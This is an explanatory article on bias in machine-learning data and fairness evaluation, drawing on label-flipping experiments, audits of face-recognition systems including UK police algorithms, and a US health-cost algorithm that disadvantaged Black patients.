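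The employer's file passes the check. If "strong" means the same in both groups, the odds for strong applicants are 3 to 2 in A and 3 to 4 in B, and the odds for weak applicants are 2 to 3 in A and 1 to 3 in B, so B's odds are half of A's in both cases. But the file would look the same if nobody were missing and the groups really differed, so passing the check shows only that the explanation is possible.

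Favier and colleagues point to a case in which this ambiguity matters. The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select recipients of childcare benefits for audit. The model led to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents and disproportionately harmed people without Dutch nationality. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreign residents more readily than Dutch ones for the same conduct, the data would overstate the difference in fraud between the two groups. Favier and colleagues think this plausible, but it can't be checked from the tips alone because they don't include offences that nobody reported.

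Telling the possible worlds apart requires information from outside the file, and the right kind depends on the suspected bias. If 500 members of B were missing, a count of everyone who applied would show it, but a count would not reveal wrong labels. The same file could come from 1,500 applicants from B, of whom 750 were qualified and 250 of those were marked down by a biased assessor. To check for this, the employer could ask independent experts to reassess a random 200 of the 1,000 people in B labelled "unqualified". They would find about 50 qualified people if the assessor was biased in this way, and none if the labels were correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) builds this kind of evidence into training. Its users describe the suspected bias as a small probabilistic program, and either set its rates from knowledge of the field or estimate them from a subset of records that have both a biased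 and an unbiased label.

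## Missing people compared with wrong labels: a controlled experiment

In Blum and Stangl's hiring model, missing people and wrong labels can each lead ordinary training to reject a whole group. Ceccon and colleagues used real records to measure which does more harm. They took seven data sets that fairness researchers often use, damaged them in controlled ways, and trained ordinary models on the damaged data without any fairness correction.

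Five of the data sets are tables: census records for predicting income (Adult) and employment (Folktables), German loan records, records of the COMPAS defendants, and crime figures for US communities. The other two are image sets, one of chest X-rays and one of photographs of skin conditions. The experiment used Adult twice, once to compare women with men and once to compare unmarried with married people, which makes eight comparisons. The models never received group membership as an input.

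Ceccon and colleagues set aside 10% or 15% of each data set, unaltered, for testing. In the rest, they either deleted a share of the disadvantaged group or changed a share of its positive labels to negative. A positive label here means the outcome that usually brings a benefit, such as a high income, a repaid loan, no reoffending or a detected disease. They repeated each experiment ten times. Their main measure was the equal-opportunity gap, which is the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. The true positive rate is the share of people with positive labels whom the model also classes as positive.

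The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images. A proxy strength of 0.5 means the other features reveal nothing about a person's group, and 1 means they identify it perfectly.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
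| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, communities not classed as white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German loans, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
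| Folktables, people not classed as white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the entire group moved the gap by 0.07 or less in seven of the eight comparisons, and sometimes narrowed it. The exception was women in Adult, where the gap still stayed at 0.09 as long as a fifth of the women remained. Flipping all the positive labels was far more damaging. The model then found only 5% of Adult's high-earning women, down from 53%, and 3% of the disease cases in women's X-rays, down from 44%.

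Flipping every positive label is the more severe of these two extremes, because it teaches the model that no woman has a high income, whereas deleting every woman leaves the model with no information about them. A lower rate of flipping is therefore more informative. Flipping one label in five opened the same gap on Adult as deleting every woman, and it widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight comparisons.

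The result also does not contradict Blum and Stangl, who were concerned with the loss of qualified people in particular. Ceccon and colleagues deleted people regardless of their labels, so the mix of labels among those who remained stayed about the same. Deletion also does little harm when the same features predict the outcome in both groups, because the model can learn most of what it needs from the advantaged group's records. Missing people should matter more when the groups differ more. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

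### How proxies direct the damage

If a model does not know who is a woman, it is not obvious how wrong labels for women could harm women alone. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this by splitting a prediction according to the group $a$ that a person with features $x$ might belong to:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

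The term $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that someone with features $x$ belongs to group $a$. When proxies are strong, this probability is close to 0 or 1, and a flexible model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group. With weak proxies, the model applies much the same blend of the groups' rules to everyone.

Suppose men and women with certain features all have a 60% chance of a high income, and the model predicts a high income when it estimates the chance at above 50%. Men make up 68% of the data, as they do in Adult. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative lowers their apparent chance to 48%. If the data contains perfect proxies for sex, the model predicts a high income for the men but not for the women. With no proxies, everyone's apparent chance is 0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 48% ≈ 56%, so the model still predicts a high income for the women despite their wrong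 labels.

Heavier bias reverses this advantage. If all the women's positive labels are flipped, their apparent chance is zero and the blend is 41%, so the model without proxies now rejects everyone.

Something similar happened on COMPAS, where proxies for race are weak. With all of the Black defendants' positive labels flipped, logistic regression correctly identified 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white ones, down from 85%, so the gap between the groups barely changed. A support vector classifier, another standard method, predicted that everyone would reoffend. Its gap fell from 0.18 to 0.00, which is perfectly fair by this measure even though the model was useless.

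Medical images show the same dependence on proxies. In an experiment first published in 2023, Jones, Glocker and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases as healthy. They did this for eleven combinations of image collection and patient characteristic. Proxy strength ranged from 0.64, for sex in a set of retinal photographs, to 0.99, for sex in a set of chest X-rays. Below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the proxies grew stronger, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

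Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* that the size of the mislabelled group also matters. They trained a network to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network can identify perfectly from the images. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two dense categories as not dense. When that manufacturer supplied 2.7% of the images, the true positive rate for its images fell from 92% to 75%, while the rates for the others changed by less than one percentage point. When it supplied 89%, the label bias shifted the features the network learned for every manufacturer's images.

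Ceccon and colleagues tried removing the proxies by repeatedly deleting the feature most correlated with the group and retraining. With each deletion, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, most clearly on Adult. But by the formula above, weaker proxies also spread the remaining error over both groups, so a smaller gap does not necessarily help the group with the wrong labels.

Jones and Glocker prove a related limit for fair representation learning, a family of methods that train a network to discard whatever reveals the group. If the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, such a method can't remove group information that ordinary training would have used without losing something useful for prediction, so removing it doesn't help. Removing it can help only if the information becomes less useful for prediction once the system is deployed, for example because it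 predicted the labellers' bias and not the disease. This explains why several benchmarks that tested on data like the training data found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

### Can leaving a group out be better than including it?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude from their experiments that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are flipped, it may be better to leave the group out of training altogether. In their direct comparison, omitting the group gave a smaller gap than flipping its labels in six of the eight cases, all except COMPAS and the chest X-rays.

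Those exceptions are doubtful. Flipping the labels of an absent group changes nothing, so the gap after omission should be the same with or without the flips. Subtracting the entries in the table above shows that when the group is omitted, the gap is 0.05 smaller on COMPAS and 0.03 smaller on the X-rays, whereas Ceccon and colleagues report that it is 0.02 and 0.03 larger.

A bigger problem is that most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Only the result for unmarried people in Adult, where the gap was 0.13 smaller with a standard deviation of 0.06, clearly exceeds one standard deviation. For the crime data, the difference is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.17. An average over ten runs varies less than a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be real, but a developer who trains one model could easily see the opposite result.

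The true positive rates of the disadvantaged groups show what omission actually did:

| Disadvantaged group | Included, original labels | Included, 20% of positives flipped | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 44% | 40% | 39% |
| Adult, unmarried people | 29% | 22% | 37% |
| Crime, communities not classed as white | 57% | 50% | 63% |
| Adult, women | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 61% | 53% | 58% |
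| German loans, people aged 25 or under | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 68% | 55% | 72% |
| Folktables, people not classed as white | 79% | 77% | 78% |

In half of the rows, omitting the group gave a higher rate than including it with its original labels. This is probably because omitting the group made the model predict positive outcomes more often, not because the model learned more about the group. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people have a high income, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people will therefore predict high incomes more often, so it will identify more of the unmarried people who have one but also produce more false positives.

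The COMPAS results support this reading. Removing Black defendants raised the true positive rate for both races, but balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, stayed at 0.67. The true negative rate must have fallen, so the model wrongly predicted "no reoffending" more often. Anyone who wants a more lenient model could also get one by lowering the decision threshold, without excluding anybody from the data. The experiments do support the narrower claim that adding a group's records with biased labels may not benefit its members.

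### Measuring fairness with biased labels

All of these results depend on the labels in the test sets. Ceccon and colleagues call those sets "unbiased", meaning that they are random samples of the original data with no bias added, but they still contain any bias the original labels had. Software extracted the X-ray labels, for instance, from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists had missed some disease more often in women, a model that repeated their mistakes would have scored well. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding bias to data that already contained an unknown amount.

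How much biased test labels distort a measurement depends on which labels are wrong. Random mislabelling, as in Blum and Stangl's model, leaves the measured true positive rate about the same. But an assessor may distrust the same applications that the model has learned to reject. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 qualified women. If the assessor wrongly labels 20 of the 40 rejected women as unqualified, the measured rate rises from 60% to 75% (60 out of 80) because the model shares the assessor's prejudice.

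Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a controlled experiment in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. Their main data set has 30,000 photographs of faces, each with a mask showing the correct area. They shrank the masks on a growing share of the women's photographs and left the men's masks unchanged. They scored the models by the overlap between the predicted and recorded areas, as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

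With half of the women's masks corrupted, the gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points measured against the recorded masks and 5.5 points against the true ones. With three quarters corrupted, the recorded gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0, so an auditor with only the recorded masks would have reported that the gap had narrowed. With all of them corrupted, the recorded gap was under 3 points and the true gap was 21.

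The model gradually learned to copy the error. When half of the women's masks were shrunk, it still drew mostly full outlines, which disagreed with the shrunken masks. As more masks were shrunk, its outlines shrank too, so they matched the recorded masks better even as they fit the actual faces worse. Wrong labels can also make the gap look larger than it is. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's masks instead, the recorded gap was 8.3 points, but the true gap was only 1.7.

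Testing against the recorded masks can also hide a successful correction. Parikh and colleagues trained a model that learned each group's style of annotation separately and then applied the men's style to everyone. With half of the women's masks corrupted, this cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. But the gap measured against the recorded masks grew slightly, from 11.5 points to 12.0, because the corrected outlines no longer matched the shrunken masks. A developer relying on those masks would have rejected the better model. The method requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels, and it can't help if every group's labels are biased.

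Wrong labels can do further damage after training, when developers choose the score above which a case counts as positive. Stanley and colleagues set this threshold so that 10% of the non-dense mammograms in a validation set would be false positives. If some dense images are mislabelled "not dense", the ones the network correctly recognises count as false positives, so the threshold has to rise to keep the rate at 10%. When the largest manufacturer's images had biased labels in training, the network still found 90% of that manufacturer's dense cases with a threshold set on clean validation labels, but the same network found only 52% with a threshold set on biased ones.

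In this experiment, the remedy that needed the fewest labels was a clean validation set, which takes far fewer than a clean training set. Carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups are scarce, and Ceccon and colleagues similarly advise developers to use them first for testing.

### How reliably fairness methods help

Ceccon and colleagues studied ordinary models, so their results don't show whether a fairness method would have repaired the damage. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine such methods on four real data sets and a synthetic one in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*. They used the same kinds of bias as Blum and Stangl's model, so unlike Ceccon and colleagues, they could delete a group's positive and negative cases at different rates. They tried 100 combinations of those rates and ten levels of label flipping, and again added no bias to the test data.

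Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than models trained with a method meant to improve fairness. Three methods held up well. Two of them reweight the training examples, one with fixed weights and the other with weights it adjusts during training. The third, exponentiated gradient, trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and picks one at random for each prediction. A version that selects a single model for all predictions was very unstable, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased.

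They also prove a bound for the fixed weights, but it gives little practical assurance. Even when all combinations of group and label are equally common, it allows the reweighted model up to 16 times the error of the best possible classifier, and it allows more when they are not. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the bound permits an error of 160%.

More recently, Parikh and colleagues tried standard fairness penalties on the face images with half of the women's masks corrupted. The penalties did not reduce the true gap, which was between 5.6 and 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. The same penalties did narrow the gap between skin tones in a set of skin-lesion images, from about 20 points to 13 or 14.

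Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested twelve methods, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. They first used synthetic medical data sets, each with a bias that one of the methods was designed to correct. Single methods reduced the equalized-odds gap by an average of 0.018, and combinations reduced it by 0.033 with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy.

They then turned to a real task, predicting which patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within two years. They trained the models on data from 8,777 patients, 9% of them Black, and tested them on 2,383 patients from other states and a later period, 28% of them Black. Only 22% of the runs with a single method and 26% of the combinations reduced the gap. On average, the gap grew by 0.07 with one method and by 0.16 with several.

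The contrast between the two experiments is unsurprising. Souligne and colleagues knew which bias the synthetic data contained and had a method suited to it. Nobody knew which biases the hospital records contained, and the test patients also differed from the training patients. The percentages come from a single medical task and may not apply to others.

Some configurations worked well. Reweighting combined with an ensemble trained on balanced samples of each group cut one model's gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no loss of accuracy. But when developers try many configurations and keep the one with the smallest gap, some of its advantage may be luck. They would need to test it on new patients, with outcomes they trust, to find out how much of the improvement is real.

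## Face recognition, from Gender Shades to the UK police database

Test labels are easier to trust for faces than for job applicants or patients, because testers can know who is in each photograph. Researchers have used this advantage since 2018, when an audit measured how often commercial software misjudged people's gender. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police use to identify suspects. Both found large gaps between groups, but the causes are harder to establish because testing a finished product doesn't reveal what data the vendor trained it on.

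### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a service could score well on both while misclassifying many darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and sorted the portraits by skin type using a six-point scale from dermatology. About 46% of the politicians had darker skin and 45% were women.

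Gender Shades also grouped people by skin type and gender together, which revealed higher error rates than either category showed alone. IBM's service was wrong for 12% of all portraits, 20% of women and 22% of darker-skinned people, but for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. No service was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women also had the highest error rates among the South African portraits alone, so differences in photography between countries don't explain the result.

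In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit | Lighter-skinned men, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
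| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those the original three had in the first audit. This suggests that publicity prompted the corrections, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. Reusing the portraits made the comparison direct, but it also meant that developers could have tuned their software to photographs of this kind.

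Both audits tested products that have since been discontinued or greatly changed. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender prediction feature.

### Guessing gender and matching identities

Amazon objected to the re-audit on the ground that guessing gender is not face recognition. The distinction is real. "Face recognition" loosely covers at least three tasks, which can fail separately:

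- Face detection finds where in an image there is a face, if there is one.
- Face analysis guesses an attribute such as gender or age.
- Face matching scores how alike two faces are, in order to decide whether they belong to the same person.

Gender Shades tested only how well systems guess gender, so it could not show how often police software would pick out the wrong person. A system can misjudge a woman's gender and still match her to her passport photograph, or guess gender perfectly and still confuse her with another woman.

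The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs, many of them from visa applications, border crossings and arrests (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). One-to-one matching compares two photographs, as at a passport gate, while one-to-many matching searches a database for one face. A false negative is a missed match between two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

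In one-to-one tests, false positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups, whereas false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. ID Tech Wire highlights that in one-to-many searches, the tests closest to police work, African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive. However, some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

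NIST has continued testing. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the ranking of one-to-one algorithms had changed but the differences between groups had persisted. The face-comparison vendor CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that, as of March 2025, the leading system wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio doesn't show how many people the software wrongly matches, because the rate for the best-served group may be close to zero.

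### Testing the police algorithm

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, usually with a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software uses an algorithm from the company Cognitec. It returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check.

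*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches but not for another 3,914, in which any face the software returned was a mistake.

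When the software only had to rank the faces, it put the right person first in all but three searches. But police can't learn from a ranking alone that the person they want is missing from the database, because some face always comes first. The software therefore also needs a threshold, the minimum similarity score a face must have to be returned. The table gives the share of true matches found at each threshold, followed by each group's false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one face.

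| Threshold | True matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the difference between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant, as was the difference between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). The size of the gaps is less certain. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their rate implies a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for white people works out at about one false match in some 1,600 searches, so one more would double the rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero. Press reports that Black women had almost 100 times the false positives of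 white women therefore rest on very few events. The absolute gap of nearly ten percentage points is much more certain.

### How the threshold changes the gap

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 shrinks the ratio between the false positive rates for Black and white people from well over 100 to 4.4, but widens the absolute gap from 5 percentage points to 39. Far more innocent people of every group appear on candidate lists at the lower threshold, yet someone who looked only at the ratio would think the system had become fairer.

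The gap exists because this algorithm tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white men. A single threshold therefore lets through more false matches for Black women. A very high threshold blocks them all, but the software then misses some true matches. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 97.9% of the true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people.

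Separate thresholds for each group would not remove the conflict. If police used 0.80 for white people and 0.90 for Black people, false positives would be close to zero for both groups, but the system would find 98.7% of the true matches for white people and 86.9% for Black people. At that level of false positives, the algorithm cannot satisfy equalized odds, the standard discussed earlier for loans and bail. To do so, its similarity scores would have to distinguish true matches from false ones equally well in every group. Separate thresholds would also require police to decide an unknown suspect's ethnicity before searching.

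In other systems, too, differences between groups depend on the threshold setting. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that an earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's software found a significant imbalance between groups only at lower thresholds. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences for a live camera system at the two higher of three thresholds. A claim that a system is unbiased therefore means little unless it specifies the threshold.

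The size of the database matters as well. If every comparison had the same independent chance $f$ of producing a false match, a search of $N$ photographs would return at least one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

A rate of 9.9% over 180,000 photographs corresponds to an $f$ of about one in 1.7 million. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so the same threshold should produce more false matches there. But the ratio between groups could well be smaller, because most false matches are photographs of people in the same group as the person searched for. In the arrest figures the laboratory cites, white men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the custody photographs had the same mix, they would include about 440 times as many white men as the test database, but about six times as many Black women.

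A false match can turn people whose custody photographs are on file into suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. To estimate who they would be, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches to match each group's share of arrests, but kept the balanced database. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked wrong faces, nine times their share of arrests. White men made up 29%, less than half their share. When the laboratory searched equally for every group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong faces.

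### What police did about the setting

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) uses internal documents to describe what followed. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

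It is hard to know how many useful leads the police lost in that fall. In the laboratory's test, even the highest threshold lost only about 8% of true matches. If police photographs had been as clear as the volunteers', a drop of three quarters would mean that most of the earlier matches were wrong. But a blurred CCTV image gets a lower score even against the right person, so the higher threshold must have removed some real leads too. To find out how many, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count the correct ones.

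The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. But the Home Office has said that at the operational setting the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive gaps are large. The 99% figure comes from clear photographs and probably overstates performance on ordinary police images.

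The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

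Police rely on human checks to catch the errors, but inspectors have since found those checks inconsistent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the police inspectorate's November report, says that some investigators did not know a match was a lead and not evidence, and that officers had relied on matches too heavily in a small number of cases. Some users had also submitted blurred photographs or ones with several faces. CaraComp, citing the same inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, and adds that police do not always log their searches. Wilding and Boffey had found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but this is weak evidence that none occurred because the logs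 are incomplete.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and the same kind of database. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those values produced no errors for any group.

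Outside that range, some differences reappeared, but they were much smaller than with the old algorithm. The fairest comparison is at thresholds where the two algorithms make about the same number of errors overall:

| Algorithm and threshold | Overall false positives | White | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

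The laboratory found no statistically significant differences in Idemia's results at this threshold. At a very strict threshold, where Idemia's software missed 5% of true matches overall, it found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women, a significant difference.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That claims more than the test showed. The safe range of thresholds came from the same clear photographs that the laboratory used to measure accuracy, and the highest false score tends to rise as a database grows. The test also found no false matches among 60 Black women, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be up to about one Black woman in twenty. The Home Office's earlier *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test was more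 careful. It said that some settings showed no significant variation between groups and that officials would monitor fairness in use.

The Home Office had expected the algorithm to enter service in 2026 but now plans to let forces roll it out from 2027, along with a new watchdog and a requirement for independent bias testing. Cognitec has meanwhile improved its own software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The company says later versions have much less bias, so some of the gap may have lasted because nobody installed an upgrade.

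### How far training data explain the gaps

Unbalanced training data could produce the errors seen in the police test. A matching network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and different lists to photographs of different people. If few of the training photographs show Black women, learning to tell Black women apart does little to reduce the average error, which is all that ERM minimises. The lists for different Black women then stay close together, so photographs of different women get high similarity scores.

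Some of NIST's evidence fits this account. Most of the algorithms it tested in 2019 produced more false positives for East Asian faces than for white ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not. Their developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, but NIST could not confirm this without the training data. Microsoft's improvement after Gender Shades may also be partly due to training data, which the company said it had broadened. But it revised the classifier at the same time, so the effect of the data alone is unknown.

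Equal numbers in the training data need not produce equal errors, just as deleting a group from the tabular data sets discussed earlier often changed little. Two studies showed this by controlling the training data directly. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks on different proportions of men and women. Balanced data did not give equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the data contained more men than women. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) studied race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Training only on African faces led to smaller differences between races than training on equal numbers from each. A smaller difference can come from lower accuracy for other groups, so neither result is enough to decide which data to use.

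Image quality is another possible cause, and it seems to affect missed matches more than false matches. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) photographed 363 people with eleven commercial camera systems and used a single algorithm to compare the images. People with darker skin got lower similarity scores when compared with their own earlier photographs, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the camera. NIST similarly found more missed matches for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in poor-quality border-crossing images, but false match rates differed between groups even in good photographs.

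The police test gives further reason to doubt that photography explains the false positives. The volunteers posed for the same cameras under similar conditions, and poor exposure of dark skin should also have affected Black men. Yet the false positive rate at the 0.80 threshold was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Face detection can't explain the gap either, because the software failed to process only one of the 3,513 images in the true-match searches. A shortage of Black women in the training data would fit this pattern, but the pattern would also fit if this particular network were worse at telling some faces apart. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

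Gender classifiers may make errors for yet another reason. Muthukumar and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, digitally lightened and darkened the skin in photographs and found that this rarely changed a classifier's answer. Their evidence pointed instead to the shapes of lips, eyes and cheeks, and to a tendency to treat make-up as a sign of being a woman. Relying on make-up would be a shortcut, and a developer who balanced only skin tones in the training data could miss it.

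### A benchmark built with consent

Better tests require photographs of many kinds of people, and developers have often taken these from the internet without asking permission. After Gender Shades, IBM released about a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr for research on fairness. Many of the people pictured did not know they were included.

Sony AI used a slower method to build its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so the researchers did not have to guess these from appearance, as many earlier projects had done. The data also include the lighting,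 the camera and features such as hairstyle, so testers can look for the cause of a performance gap between groups.

The Sony team used the benchmark to test existing models on several tasks, including face detection and one-to-one matching. Matching was less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the team traced this to greater variation in their hairstyles between photographs. An auditor with only gender labels would have found the gap but not this explanation. The team also found that a model that answers questions about images gave stereotyped or offensive answers about some groups more often than others.

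FHIBE would be of limited use for choosing a police threshold. Its participants knew they were taking part in a photography project, and their pictures do not resemble CCTV stills. It is also too small, because a subgroup of 100 people yields only 4,950 pairs, while false matches in the police test occurred about once in 1.7 million comparisons even for Black women at a threshold of 0.80. Measuring errors that rare requires a very large collection of faces, such as the custody photographs in the police test, but the people in those photographs never agreed to take part.

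## A US health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

No record measures how much medical care a person needs, so developers who want to predict need have to choose a measurable substitute. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed how much this choice matters in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm ranked patients by how much it expected their care to cost in the following year. By industry estimates, organisations applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

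Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

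### From unequal care to unequal scores

The bias came from differences in the care that patients received. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even people with insurance can lack transport to a clinic or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' attitudes. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

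The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but it did not use race. Someone who sees fewer specialists has fewer claims and will probably cost less next year as well. An algorithm that predicts cost correctly will give that person a lower score than it gives an equally ill patient who gets more care. Because the hospital applied one cut-off to everyone, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach it.

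At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

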